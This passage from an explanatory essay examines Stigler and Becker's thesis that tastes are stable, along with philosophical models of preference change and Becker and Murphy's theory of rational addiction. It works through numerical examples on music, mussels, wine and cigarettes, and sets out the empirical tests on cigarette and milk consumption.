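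The premises support the advice, and perhaps the convention, but not the claim about people. Even if economists learn more when they look for a price, it doesn't follow that there is one to find in every case. A detective who does well by always suspecting the spouse has not shown that spouses commit all murders. Stigler and Becker could point to their four successful cases, but they had no way of counting failures. They said at the outset that they were not claiming to be clever enough to explain everything, so an unexplained case could be attributed to the economist's limits rather than to a flaw in the thesis.

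Critics object that nothing could refute the thesis. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (2001), written for the Mises Institute, Gene Callahan complains that Stigler and Becker "define changes in taste out of existence". He acknowledges they would accept that a person may like chocolate ice cream one year and vanilla the next. They would say that the person's consumption capital had changed while the underlying taste, which nobody can observe, stayed constant.

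The complaint is correct about the thesis as a whole. However a person's utility function changes from year to year, a single function of consumption and the date can match each year's function in that year, and this single function never changes. The date stands in for capital here, much as it stood in for everything unmeasured in the demand studies that Brown and Deaton surveyed.

Economists can reply that they don't test such general claims. They test particular models, and a particular model of capital can fail, as the one in the example did if the listener went straight back to 5 hours after the closure. Stigler and Becker also conceded that stable behaviour when prices and incomes are changing "might contradict" their approach, and they worked out the model of the shopper who searches only now and then to deal with such behaviour. I find this reply adequate as a defence of the advice.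 It doesn't support the claim that tastes really are stable, because when one capital model fails, the economist only writes another.

### Whether the choices really leave a tie

Few critics dispute that choices often fit both explanations. Pollak agrees that for predicting behaviour it is "mere semantics" whether economists attribute a difference to unobserved tastes or unobserved household technology. Some evidence suggests the problem is worse than a tie between the two.

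As the weak axiom illustrated, economists can test the stability of preferences and the rationality of choices only together. Jacobs points out that a test result can have other explanations too. If the test relies on a particular formula for utility, the formula may be wrong. Following Amartya Sen, Jacobs adds that a person with stable and rational preferences may have decided to act against them. Choices may also pass the test by accident.

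The results of such tests differ with the method. Studies of consumption over long periods have rarely found violations of revealed preference theory, but Jacobs notes that incomes rose for most of those periods, which left few opportunities for a violation. If a household gets richer every year, it usually could not have afforded this year's purchases last year, and in that case they cannot contradict last year's choices. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem, and a 1997 experiment by Sippel found substantial rates of violation. Because a laboratory session is short, a lasting change in taste seems a less likely cause there than inconsistency, but that interpretation again relies on an assumption about how quickly tastes change.

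### Whether capital constrains a theory more than tastes do

I think the case for the convention is weakest in its claim that fixed tastes constrain a theory more. Michael and Becker argued in 1973 that, because no social science had a well-developed theory of how preferences form, an economist who allowed them to change could explain any observation and learn nothing. Jacobs points out that the same criticism applies to models with stable preferences. If the assumed preference structure is complex enough, an economist can fit it to any sequence of decisions after the event, and a prime example of an unobservable factor that allows this is the kind of human capital Stigler and Becker use. Callahan makes the same point against Steven Landsburg, who advises economists in a textbook to avoid explaining behavior by changes in taste because nobody can observe them, though nobody can observe consumption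 capital either.

Suppose an economist in the music example has ten years of data on listening hours. If b can take any value in any year, ten values of b will fit the data perfectly, and so will ten values of S if S can vary as freely. Under the growth rule, the economist can choose only a starting point, a rate of fading and a rate of learning, and these three numbers may well fail to fit ten years of data. But the economist can impose the same rule on b, so calling the thing that grows "capital" adds no further constraint.

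Stigler and Becker's appeal to the law of demand does not help much, because an economist who can't observe the shadow price of appreciation can always infer that it has fallen. The law may also hold under weaker assumptions than they suggest. As Pollak recalls, Becker himself argued in 1962 that many standard results about demand follow from the budget alone, whether or not consumers maximise anything. A person with no tastes who picked at random among all the affordable splits of 10 hours would still obey the law of demand on average, listening for 5 hours at p = 1 and 2.5 hours at p = 2.

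The label can also cover a wide range of things, from musical training to the virtue that Dabbs treats as "a tool rather than taste". If it can cover virtue, it is hard to think of a trait it must exclude.

Callahan sharpens the question of why people with the same tastes end up with different addictions. If heroin gives its users less and less, why don't they switch to music, which would give them more and more? And if heroin is still the better choice, why don't the music lovers take it? Different stocks of capital might be the answer, but then the difference in starting stocks needs explaining. Unless someone can trace where each person's capital came from, appealing to capital only relabels the difference between people.

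Pollak raises a different difficulty, which affects the shadow prices themselves. Pollak and Wachter asked what happens if people care how they spend their time, for instance because they like cooking and dislike cleaning. An hour in the kitchen then produces both a dinner and a pleasant hour, which economists call joint production. The practised cook's dinner cost $6 in ingredients and half an hour of time worth $10. If the cook enjoys that half hour as much as something worth $7 (an invented figure), the dinner costs only $9. An equally skilled cook who gets no pleasure from cooking pays the full $16. An economist who saw the first cook making more dinners might explain it by the lower shadow price, but the price is lower because of a taste. Pollak thinks joint production is pervasive. It must be common in music, where most people enjoy listening and do not treat it as a chore that yields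 appreciation.

In *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics*, Rosenberg (1985) describes Becker's theory of the consumer as a rearrangement of the conventional one. The conventional theory can be derived from Becker's, as Becker acknowledged, although the utility function then contains items foreign to the conventional theory. In the music example, the derivation only requires rewriting √(Sm) as √S times √m.

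Stigler and Becker have a reply to all this, which I think is fairly good, although it concerns economists more than tastes. An economist who writes "capital" is led to ask questions familiar from the study of schooling and factories, such as how the person acquired it, how quickly it wears out, and whether it is worth acquiring at sixty. Stigler and Becker got their predictions about the old and the young from such questions. An economist who writes "tastes" could ask them too, and those who built habit-formation models asked some of them, but the word does not bring them to mind. So the capital explanation may well constrain an economist who works through these questions, but anyone who uses "capital" as a name for whatever changed is in the same position as someone who blames tastes.

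### Whether the more productive explanation should win

Even if the capital explanation proved more productive in some field, some critics would still not adopt it, or would adopt it only for certain purposes.

Simplicity is a poor basis for a general rule, because the capital explanation is simpler in some cases and the taste explanation is simpler in others. People sometimes defend the convention as simpler because it uses one utility function instead of many, but the function is only part of the theory. In the music example, the taste explanation needs one number that goes from 0.5 to 1. The capital explanation needs one number that goes from 0.25 to 1, and also a commodity called appreciation that the listener makes at home, so the taste explanation is slightly simpler. This changes if economists already need the capital for some other reason, as they do with schooling, which they use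 to explain wages. They can then explain why educated people listen to more classical music without adding anything new. Jacobs takes from Friedman the view that an economist should judge a model by how exact its predictions are for the purpose in hand, and should weigh any gain in exactness against the added complexity, which would mean deciding case by case.

Pollak says that the choice of explanation makes no difference to prediction but can change whether a policy is judged to raise or lower people's welfare, citing his 1978 article, *Endogenous tastes in demand and welfare analysis*. An economist who adopts the capital explanation because it is convenient for forecasting, and then uses it to decide whether the listener is better off, is assuming that it is true, but the tie-breaking argument gives no reason to think so.

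Tastes seem to matter in economics even if everybody has the same unchanging ones, although Callahan suggests that economists could then drop the subject because tastes would never be relevant to any question. Whether a growing skill makes people listen more or less depends on σ, which is a feature of what people want. Unchanging tastes can't explain a difference between two years, but they help to determine what a change in price or skill will do. Rosenberg more accurately describes tastes as both intractable and indispensable. Economists need them, together with people's expectations, to explain choices at all. They also need them to judge which arrangements are morally acceptable, because on the usual view such arrangements are compromises between competing preferences. Stigler and Becker reduced how often economists have to mention tastes, but did not remove tastes from the theory.

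*De gustibus est disputandum* (Emmett, 2006) replies to Stigler and Becker in the voice of Frank Knight, a founder of the Chicago tradition in economics who taught Stigler and died five years before *De Gustibus* appeared. Emmett wrote the answer he thought Knight would have given, in the acerbic style of Knight's reviews from the 1920s and 1930s. He pretended that Knight wrote it at about the time of Stigler and Becker's article, so that Knight could predict and lament the spread of economic explanations into law, sociology and political science. Emmett's Knight attacks the article's philosophy more than its economic results, and his title, which means "there is disputing about tastes", contradicts theirs.

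The historical Knight had argued that people want to have better wants as well as to satisfy the ones they have. Suppose a friend persuades Marshall's concertgoer that he has been wasting his evenings on sentimental rubbish, and he starts going to hear Bach. He would say that he had been wrong about what was worth listening to. Under the stable-tastes convention, the friend lowered the cost of something he had wanted all along. Bach may well have become easier for him to follow, and his ticket purchases would fit that account. But if nothing else changed, it is hard to see what he and his friend were arguing about.

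## Changes of belief and changes of desire

The concertgoer's friend may have told him something he did not know, such as how a fugue works, or may have left his beliefs alone and changed what he cares about in music. Economists can easily explain the effect of new information under the stable-tastes convention, which has always been compatible with learning. How much preference change they can explain under it therefore depends on how often a change of preference is really a change of belief.

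### Fundamental and derived preferences

A man who loves mussels hears that sewage has got into the local mussel beds, so he orders pasta instead. He likes mussels as much as ever and will go back to them when the water is clean. His sister hasn't heard about the sewage, but after twenty years of eating mussels she has stopped enjoying them, and she orders pasta too. The brother prefers pasta because he wants to stay well and believes the mussels could make him ill. Philosophers call this a derived preference. The sister's preference is fundamental, because she just likes pasta better now and can't point to any further want behind it.

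Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), define a fundamental preference as one that no other preference, together with the person's beliefs, justifies or grounds. By grounding they mean a non-causal kind of dependence. For example, if you want the winning lottery ticket and believe it is the one on the left, that desire and that belief together ground your desire for the left-hand ticket.

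The philosopher Richard Bradley doubts that any preference is immune to new information. People want to be rich, he notes, but not if their neighbours will kill them out of envy, and even a preference for chocolate ice cream over strawberry depends on beliefs. Strohmaier and Messerli accept this, since their definition does not require immunity. But they argue that some preferences rest on no others. Otherwise the chain of reasons would either go on forever, which a finite brain could not store, or run in a circle. Someone who prefers philosophy to finance because they prefer thought to money, and prefers thought to money because they prefer philosophy to finance, has given no reason for either preference. Stigler and Becker could accept this argument and still claim that the preferences at the bottom of the chain stay the same.

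### Bradley's three models

Bradley (2009), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, examines a version of the thesis that includes beliefs. In this version, people maximise expected utility relative to fixed and universal tastes, and this provides a general framework for explaining behaviour. He compares three models that differ in what they allow to change.

All three use the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's framework. A person has a degree of belief in each statement, between 0 and 1, and a desirability for it, which measures how welcome the news of its truth would be. The desirability of an option is the average desirability of the ways it could turn out, weighted by how likely the person thinks each is. P and V stand for the old beliefs and desirabilities, and Q and W for the new ones.

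Suppose the brother rates good mussels at 10, bad mussels at −90 and pasta at 6. He thinks there is a 2 percent chance that officials have closed the mussel beds. If they have, he thinks the mussels are as likely to be bad as good, and if they haven't, he is sure the mussels are good. That makes the chance of bad mussels 1 percent. The desirability of eating mussels is then 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−90) = 9, so he orders them instead of pasta.

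**Ordinary conditioning** applies when he learns some statement A for certain. The rule is

Q(B) = P(B | A)

so his new belief in B is the belief he already had in B on the supposition that A. If he learns that the beds have closed, his belief that the mussels are bad rises to 0.5. Eating them now has a desirability of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, and he orders pasta. What he thinks of illness has not changed, and neither has his view of what a closure means. This model holds fundamental beliefs and fundamental desires fixed, so every change of preference comes from information.

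**Jeffrey conditioning** covers cases in which he learns nothing for certain. Suppose he half-hears a radio bulletin over the noise of the kitchen and comes away thinking that there is a 40 percent chance the beds have closed. The rule is

Q(B) = Σ P(B | Aᵢ) × Q(Aᵢ)

where the Aᵢ are possibilities of which exactly one is true, here "closed" and "open". His belief that the mussels are bad becomes 0.5 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.2, and the desirability of eating them falls to −10. Any probability of closure above 8 percent would have been enough to put pasta ahead. The rule does not say where the 40 percent came from. It would apply equally well if he had heard no bulletin and had merely become nervous, which is how this model can include changes in prior beliefs as well as in information. Fundamental desires remain fixed.

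**Generalised conditioning** lets those change too, and the sister needs it. Beliefs follow Jeffrey's rule. For desirabilities, Strohmaier and Messerli give this rule from Bradley's later book:

W(B) = Σ [V(B | Aᵢ) + W(Aᵢ)] × Q(Aᵢ | B)

V(B | Aᵢ) is what B adds to the desirability of things once Aᵢ is true, and W(Aᵢ) is the new desirability of Aᵢ. Suppose the sister used to rate mussels at 9 and pasta at 6, and is choosing between two restaurants that each serve one dish a night. The harbour restaurant serves mussels on 80 percent of nights and pasta on the rest, and the trattoria does the reverse. She cares only about the food, so V(B | Aᵢ) is zero. The harbour restaurant used to score 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 = 8.4, against 6.6 for the trattoria. When her rating of mussels drops to 2, the scores become 2.8 and 5.2, and she switches restaurants.

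The rule explains the switch of restaurants but takes the drop from 9 to 2 as given. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that such a model determines how a change spreads through a person's other preferences, but not why the change occurred or whether it should have. An economist who can enter any new desirability at any time has the "endless degrees of freedom" that Stigler and Becker complained about.

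But Jeffrey conditioning gives the defender of fixed tastes similar freedom with beliefs. Someone who may revise prior beliefs whenever necessary can keep desires fixed in a great many cases, but only by replacing an unexplained change in desire with an unexplained change in belief. Bradley makes this point against Becker. In a passage that Strohmaier and Messerli quote, he writes that the suppositions about beliefs needed to keep tastes constant "may well be as ad hoc" as the assumptions about changing tastes that they replace, and that the evidence may constrain them no better. He is claiming that the stable-tastes view is not automatically more disciplined, not that tastes change often.

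His own account of how people change is less mechanical than either. In an earlier paper, *The kinematics of belief and desire* (2007), he treats a change of preference as a matter of judgement and making up one's mind, rather than as the output of fixed desires plus information.

### When different properties come to matter

In *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (2011), Franz Dietrich and Christian List represent each option as a point in a space with several dimensions. For wine, these might be sweetness, price, acidity and oak. At any time only some dimensions are "motivationally salient", meaning that they help shape the person's preferences. The preferences can change when a dimension becomes or stops being salient, even if the person learns nothing new about any wine.

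Suppose a drinker cares only about sweetness and price. A supermarket wine earns 3 points for sweetness and 4 for price, a total of 7. A better wine earns 3 for sweetness and 1 for price, a total of 4, so the drinker buys the supermarket wine. The drinker then comes to care about oak, which earns the better wine 5 more points. It now scores 9 and the drinker buys it, though its label may have mentioned oak all along.

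The additive scoring follows from two axioms. First, the drinker is indifferent between wines that differ only on dimensions that are not salient. Second, if every possible addition to the salient dimensions would change the drinker's preference between two wines, those wines must differ on some dimension that was not already salient. Dietrich and List prove that preferences satisfy both axioms exactly when each dimension has its own fixed value function and the person ranks options by adding up the values on the salient dimensions.

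The proof requires at least three "effective" dimensions, meaning that each would produce some strict preference if it alone were salient. The dimensions must also be continuous, like length or price, and the preferences must have no sudden jumps. With five dimensions there are 32 possible sets of salient ones, so without the axioms a modeller might need 32 separate utility functions. The theorem reduces these to five functions of one variable each.

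Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from*, give a version for yes-or-no properties. A cake may be sweet, healthy, both or neither. A person for whom only sweetness is salient prefers the sweet, unhealthy cake to the healthy, unsweet one. If only health is salient, perhaps after a bout of gallstones, the same person prefers the healthy one. A single "weighing relation", which ranks combinations of properties and never changes, produces both rankings. The theorem requires that if two sets of properties can each be salient, the properties they share can be salient on their own. Without that condition, the axioms would allow a property to count in favour of an option in one state of mind and against it in another, and no single weighing relation could produce both preferences.

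Strohmaier and Messerli conclude that Dietrich and List's model doesn't describe fundamental change, because the changing preferences derive from a fixed, preference-like weighing relation. They give the example of a student whose weighing relation ranks any course with a lot of mathematics below a course with no relevant properties. Whatever becomes salient to her, she can never come to prefer physics to medicine if physics involves a lot of mathematics and medicine does not. But people who dread mathematics sometimes come to love it, and it is hard to see why a model should rule that out. Dietrich and List offer a reading on which the weighing relation is a stable preference over options as the person perceives them, and they think psychology may have to decide between the two readings.

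Dietrich and List's model can be refuted once a researcher specifies it further. For example, if no more than three yes-or-no properties can be salient at once, a person can sort options into at most eight levels of preference, and a ninth would refute the hypothesis. But Dietrich and List also allow the axioms to be read as rules for identifying the dimensions correctly. On that reading, a preference that breaks an axiom shows only that the modeller identified the dimensions wrongly. This protects the theory from evidence in much the same way as consumption capital protects stable tastes.

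### Four hard cases

One of Dietrich and List's examples is a capitalist businessman who survives a plane crash and devotes the rest of his life to charity. On the stable-tastes account, he always wanted to do some good before he died, and the crash made him think he might die sooner. This explanation requires that he learned something, although he presumably already knew that planes crash and that he was mortal. An economist can use Jeffrey conditioning to say that death came to seem nearer without his learning any new fact. But then he should also save less for his old age and take out more life insurance, because those decisions depend on the same belief. If he gives his money away but doesn't change his saving or insurance, that belief is probably not what changed.

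The informational account does better with another of their examples, a racist who gives up his racism after befriending a neighbour of a different racial background. He may have held false beliefs that the neighbour corrected. If that is all that happened, accurate information from a source he trusted should have worked nearly as well as the friendship.

Conversions also raise the question of why the same experience changes one person and not another. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine two medical students, Doyle and Paris, who prefer medicine to physics by the same margin and both see a patient die. They already knew that patients die, so neither learns anything relevant, but Doyle switches to physics and Paris stays. Strohmaier and Messerli suggest that Paris was more committed to her preference, meaning that it would take a more intense experience to overturn it. This proposal at least addresses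 when a preference will change. But if the only evidence that Paris was more committed is that she stayed, her commitment explains no more than unmeasured capital does.

Becoming a parent can change what someone will give up sleep or take risks for. Under the convention, the parent always wanted, say, affection or the chance to raise somebody well, and the baby made this much easier to obtain. This is somewhat plausible for affection in general. It fits less well when parents seem to want this particular child to flourish, whether or not they get any affection in return. To keep tastes fixed, the economist has to include in the childless person's utility function a concern for every child they might have had, inactive until one of them arrives.

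Strohmaier and Messerli add a physical argument. If preferences are states of the brain, then pregnancy, like heroin, might be expected to alter them directly, and a defender of fixed tastes must explain why it doesn't. This gives some reason to expect change, but it does not show that tastes are what changed. Skills and habits are in the brain too, so Stigler and Becker could reply that heroin destroys euphoric capital there rather than changing tastes. Strohmaier and Messerli also concede that existing models of preference change may not describe such cases well.

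News that causes grief can change someone's preferences without giving them a reason to change. In Strohmaier and Messerli's example, an outgoing person who loves social events gets a letter saying that a close friend has died, and no longer wants to go out. They hold that this is a fundamental change. The news caused the new preference, but the preference does not follow from the news together with something else the person wanted. An economist might answer that the friend was an input to enjoyable evenings, so the shadow price of enjoyment has gone up. That explains why the person avoids parties the two used to attend together. To explain why they avoid other parties too, the economist must suppose that bereavement makes all enjoyment more expensive, which is close to saying that the person no longer enjoys things. A possible test is the rare case where the letter turns out to be a mistake.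 If the new preference derived from the belief, correcting the belief should completely restore the old one.

An acquired taste is the easiest of the four cases to explain under the convention. *Preference Discovery* describes a woman who had a mistaken idea of how much she would like celeriac and learned better by eating it. On this account she had liked it all along, and might have gone without it all her life if nobody had induced her to try some. This seems right if she liked it from the first mouthful. If she needed ten helpings, a defender of this account has to explain why the first nine misled her.

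The discovery story also fits poorly with Becker's other commitments. If people discover their tastes by accident, they must be poor at predicting what they will like. *Preference Discovery* recounts that the economist Tibor Scitovsky held in 1976 that people predict their tastes poorly, and that Becker argued the opposite in 1996. The paper cites mixed evidence that leans towards Scitovsky's view. People predict fairly well when an experience is familiar and immediate, yet a 1995 study by Loewenstein and Adler found that they fail to foresee changes in their own tastes. Becker's argument that addicts choose knowingly requires good foresight, so an economist who explains acquired tastes by discovery has to assume less foresight than Becker did.

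Chapman and Gneezy (2024) distinguish preference discovery from acquired taste, and both from habit formation, in which motivation changes but preferences need not. Dietrich and List would add the case of a wine drinker who begins to care about oak. All of these can lead to the same weekly shopping, so we often cannot tell them apart by what someone buys, as with skill and taste in music.

### Enough states to keep every desire fixed

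A defender of the convention can explain all these cases by dividing the options more finely and treating every change of preference as learning which of the finer options is on offer. Dietrich and List describe this strategy but reject it as a general solution. For the sister, "eating mussels" becomes two outcomes, eating them when they please her and eating them when they don't. On this account, she has always rated the first at 9 and the second at 2, and has only learned which one the restaurant would serve her. Some models of AI systems that learn preferences also treat a change in a person's choices as this kind of learning.

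If nothing limits the states, the economist can always keep desires fixed by inventing a state for each ranking the person has ever held, much as a utility function that includes the date can match any history of tastes. We therefore cannot predict what someone will do just from knowing that their desires are fixed in this sense. The economist still has to explain why the sister entered the state in which mussels do not please her.

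A person whose desires are fixed, and whose learning obeys the rules of probability, cannot expect news to raise or lower their rating of an option on average. Before any news, the brother thinks there is a 2 percent chance he will hear that the beds have closed, which would make mussels worth −40 to him, and a 98 percent chance he will hear that they are open, which would make mussels worth 10. The average is 0.02 × (−40) + 0.98 × 10 = 9, which is what mussels are worth to him now. The two must be equal, because if he expected the news to lower his rating on average, he should have lowered it already.

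People sometimes foresee that their preferences will change. In Dietrich and List's example, a man fighting an alcohol addiction refuses to enter a bar because he predicts that, once he is inside, the attractions of wine will reverse his preference against drinking it. If the bar only gave him information, he would have no reason to distrust his better-informed self. Dietrich and List add that ordinary learning narrows the possibilities, so it cannot easily account for someone who switches back and forth between two preferences as the surroundings change. It also requires the person to have given every relevant outcome some probability beforehand, so nothing could come as a complete surprise.

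These objections apply more to the informational route than to Stigler and Becker's, although Strohmaier and Messerli treat their theory as a case of the same strategy. Stigler and Becker's theory also includes capital, which decays, so it can describe a churchgoer who lapses and returns. They could also explain why the man stays out of the bar by adding a cost of resisting wine when it is in front of him. But they would then be counting the effort of resisting as part of the outcome, and so again distinguishing outcomes more finely to fit the case.

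If defenders of the convention allow only a modest list of states and ordinary learning, their claim that desires are fixed could be false, and the man outside the bar is evidence against it. If they add as many states as they need to preserve the claim, it can't be refuted, but it predicts nothing. Dietrich and List also object that keeping desires fixed this way requires the person to hold beliefs and preferences about all these finer options, which seems too much to ask of a human mind.

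Strohmaier and Messerli also answer Stigler and Becker's claim that no other approach has comparable generality and power. A theory that allows tastes to change includes the fixed-tastes theory as a special case, so it is at least as general. But they concede that in 1977 Stigler and Becker could fairly have said that no model of changing preferences was as rigorous as theirs. Strohmaier and Messerli still advise anyone tempted by such a model to look for a stable-tastes explanation. Someone studying fashion who assumes that tastes changed may never ask whether people were buying social distinction all along.

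## Rational addiction as a test of stable tastes

The claim that tastes are stable can be proved wrong only if economists limit the states a person can be in and say in advance how one state leads to the next. The best-known attempt to do this concerns addiction, which seems hard to explain with fixed tastes. *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy 1988) gives the addict a utility function that never changes, as Stigler and Becker had done for heroin, and assumes that the addict foresees how today's use will affect tomorrow's. Economists have since tested the resulting prediction about prices against sales of cigarettes and also of milk, which is not addictive.

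### The model

In Becker and Murphy's model, a person's utility at any moment is

u(y, c, S)

where c is current use of the addictive good, y is everything else the person consumes, and S is the consumption capital that past use has built up. Stigler and Becker's heroin user made euphoria at home. Becker and Murphy leave out the home-made commodity and let the stock affect utility directly. The stock grows with use and fades with time:

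rate of change of S = c − δS

where δ is the rate of fading. The person chooses the lifetime path of c and y that gives the most utility their wealth can buy, discounting later utility at a yearly rate σ. As in the 1977 account of heroin, the shadow price includes the later harm, which here extends to the person's earnings.

A larger stock has two effects on a drinker. It lowers the utility of any given evening's drinking, which psychologists call tolerance. It can also raise the value of one more drink, and this is what makes past use encourage present use. The second effect is not sufficient, because a larger stock also raises the shadow price if each addition to it does more damage than the last. Past use raises present use only when

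(σ + 2δ) × α_cS > −α_SS

α_cS measures how much extra stock raises the value of one more unit of use, and −α_SS measures how fast the damage from each extra unit of stock grows. Suppose α_cS is 1 and −α_SS is 0.5. For someone who discounts at 10 percent and whose stock fades at 30 percent, the left side is 0.7, which exceeds 0.5, so the good is potentially addictive. For someone who doesn't discount and whose stock fades at 20 percent, it is 0.4, so the good is not.

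This partly explains why only some users become addicts, which Stigler and Becker had left open. But how much a person cares about the future is itself a taste, so explaining addiction by impatience brings back differences in taste. Becker and Murphy offer two ways around this. First, someone with ten years left to live behaves roughly like someone who discounts at 10 percent, whatever their attitude to time. Second, events such as a divorce or the stress of fighting in Vietnam can add directly to the stock of capital. Different experiences can then lead two people with the same utility function, wealth and prices to different outcomes. Economists can observe a divorce, but not how much capital it adds.

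### Why an expected price rise lowers use today

The prediction that sets the model apart needs only two years to derive. Take a smoker whose benefit from smoking c₁ cigarettes a day this year and c₂ next year, in money, is

this year: 12c₁ − ½c₁²
next year: 12c₂ − ½c₂² + ½c₁c₂ − 9c₁

The term ½c₁c₂ means that smoking this year makes next year's cigarettes more valuable. The term 9c₁ is the harm that this year's smoking does next year. The numbers are invented, and the smoker counts both years equally.

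The smoker does best by smoking this year until the last cigarette is worth its price:

12 − c₁ + ½c₂ − 9 = price this year

and next year until

12 + ½c₁ − c₂ = price next year

If the price is 2 in both years, the solution is 8 cigarettes a day this year and 14 next year. If the smoker learns that the price will rise to 5 next year, the solution becomes 6 this year and 10 next year, so the smoker cuts down by two cigarettes a day before the price changes.

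The reason is that the smoker will smoke less next year, so the extra enjoyment that each cigarette this year adds to next year's smoking falls from 7 to 5, while the harm stays at 9. A short-sighted smoker, who ignores next year, smokes 10 a day this year in either case.

The example also shows why a lasting price rise has more effect than a temporary one. If the price rises to 5 this year only, the far-sighted smoker cuts down from 8 to 4, but if it rises to 5 in both years, the smoker cuts down to 2. Becker and Murphy conclude that long-run demand tends to be more responsive to price for addictive goods than for other goods, and that severe punishments that greatly raise the cost of heroin would substantially reduce its use in the long run. Stigler and Becker had concluded in 1977 that imprisoning dealers would reduce addicts' use only a little. Both models hold tastes fixed, but they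 have opposite implications for drug policy because Stigler and Becker's ties harmful addiction to inelastic demand, while Becker and Murphy's ties addiction to a strong link between use at different times.

### Runaway habits, quitting and binges

The strength of this link determines whether a habit settles at a steady level. Suppose half the stock fades each year, and a person with a stock of 10 smokes 5 a day, which replaces what fades. If each extra unit of stock raises smoking by 0.4, someone with a stock of 12 smokes 5.8, and the stock falls to 11.8 and keeps falling towards 10. If each extra unit raises smoking by 0.55, the same person smokes 6.1, and the stock rises to 12.1 and keeps rising. At the same rate, someone who starts at 8 smokes 3.9, and the stock shrinks until the person gives up. Becker and Murphy call 10 an unstable steady state in this second case.

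They use such states to explain why few people smoke lightly for years. A person just above the unstable level becomes a heavy smoker and a person just below it stops, so cigarette use clusters near zero and at a substantial amount. Unstable states also allow temporary events to have lasting effects. A soldier who drinks heavily under stress may come home with a stock above the unstable level and stay addicted, though most Vietnam veterans who had become addicted to drugs stopped after they returned.

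The model cannot easily produce fast escalation, though. In its basic version, where utility is quadratic and each addition to use or stock is worth less than the last, the gap from an unstable level can widen no faster than half the person's discount rate σ. That limit is 5 percent a year for someone who discounts the future at 10 percent, and zero for someone who does not discount it. Stigler and Becker had argued that stable tastes imply no time preference, so on their stricter view this kind of runaway addiction would require a short life expectancy.

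Faster changes need a stronger link between past and present use. If each cigarette this year added more than 1, instead of ½, to the value of each of next year's, the smoker would do best this year to smoke either nothing or as much as possible, depending on the harm. Becker and Murphy use this to explain quitting "cold turkey". In their account, a slightly smaller stock of past use, or a slightly higher price, changes the best plan from heavy use to none, so the smoker stops all at once and accepts a large short-term loss for a larger gain later. They add that a rational smoker may put off quitting while looking for a less painful method, and may fail several times.

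Becker and Murphy's model needs two stocks to produce binges. For overeating, they suppose that "eating capital" raises the appetite and builds up and fades quickly, while body weight lowers the appetite and changes slowly. As a person eats more, eating capital rises first, which makes the person eat still more. Weight eventually rises enough to reduce eating. Eating capital then runs down, so the person goes on eating little even after weight starts to drop. When weight is low enough, the cycle starts again. The derivation proves that a consistent planner with fixed tastes could binge, but not that anyone who binges is following such a plan.

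Critics have emphasized this gap. The economist Ole Rogeberg has argued that economists treat theories of this kind as possibly true explanations, and use them to judge people's welfare, even though the theories rest on wildly inaccurate assumptions and ad hoc stories. The philosopher Jon Elster objects that many addicts are ambivalent and want help to control themselves, which a person carrying out the best available plan would not need. Becker and Murphy had compared the smoker who wants to stop but can't to a single person who wants to marry but can't, since each will act once they find a way to make the benefits exceed the costs. The comparison fits a smoker who is still looking for a tolerable way to quit, but it fits less well when a smoker gives their cigarettes to a friend and asks not to get them back.

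### Cigarettes

Becker and Murphy first pointed to health news as evidence that smokers look ahead. By one estimate they cite, cigarette consumption per head was 34 percent lower eleven years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking. Smokers who cared only about the present would not have responded to a disease twenty years away. The drop is evidence against complete short-sightedness, but a smoker could respond to such news without having a consistent lifetime plan.

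For a test of the price prediction, Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, asked whether lower past and future prices raise current smoking in the United States. They worked from a condition that the best plan must satisfy each year:

this year's use = constant + θ × last year's use + φ × next year's use − b × this year's price

Next year's use belongs in the equation because it reflects everything the smoker expects to happen later. A positive θ means past use encourages present use, and a positive φ means the smoker looks ahead. Because unmeasured influences on this year's smoking may also affect smoking in the years before and after, the researchers used past and future prices to isolate the part of last year's and next year's use that prices explain.

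The results tended to support the model. People smoked more in a given year when prices were lower in other years, and the long-run price elasticity was almost twice the short-run one. The researchers concluded that a higher federal cigarette tax would raise considerably less extra revenue in the long run than at first.

The equation gives a ratio of two if θ and φ are both 0.4. Suppose a lasting tax rise will eventually cut smoking by 8 packs a month. Half of the remaining gap closes each year, so smoking is down by 4 packs a month in the first year, 6 in the second and 7 in the third. The remaining gaps are 4, 2 and 1, which fit the equation because 0.4 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.

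Surveys of individuals gave more mixed support. In *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* (1990), Chaloupka estimated that higher prices would reduce smoking among both current smokers and people who had ever smoked, but found that younger and less educated people behave much more myopically than older and more educated people. Becker and Murphy had called the behaviour of the young "persuasive evidence" of foresight, because smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by over a third between 1964 and 1975. Smoking can fall after a health scare for many reasons, including parents' disapproval, so Chaloupka's comparison is more direct evidence.

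*The Impact of Addiction Information on Cigarette Consumption* found that the next year's consumption helped to explain Americans' smoking in a given year only from 1979, after the release of information about addiction. Smokers can't plan around an effect they haven't heard of, so the finding fits fixed tastes and better information. But the finding depends on the coefficient φ, which economists soon had reason to distrust.

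### Milk

Auld and Grootendorst, in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction* (2004), applied the standard equation to Canadian data on goods not usually considered addictive. They found that milk, eggs and oranges appeared to be rationally addictive, and that milk appeared more addictive than cigarettes.

A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose nobody plans their milk drinking, but it differs from its average each year by a random amount, and half of each year's difference carries over to the next, perhaps because diets change slowly. Neighbouring years then have a correlation of ½, and years two apart have a correlation of ¼. A plain regression of this year's milk on last year's and next year's gives a coefficient b for each, where b + ¼b = ½, so b is 0.4. Both coefficients are the same as for the far-sighted smoker above. The regression treats next year's milk as a cause of this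 year's, but both reflect the same slow drift.

Using prices to isolate the planned part of consumption should remove this problem, but it doesn't always. Auld and Grootendorst simulated consumption series without addiction and found that false positives were likely when consumption was strongly correlated from year to year, or when even a small part of the variation in prices responded to demand. They concluded that yearly totals are often not enough to distinguish rational addiction from mere persistence.

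In 2017, Laporte and colleagues pointed out another defect in the equation. The best plan must satisfy it, but many absurd plans do too, so estimates based on it are unreliable. The example of the 8 packs satisfies the equation because the distance from the final level halves each year. A path on which the distance doubles each year also satisfies it, since 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 is also 2, but nobody's smoking doubles its distance from normal forever.

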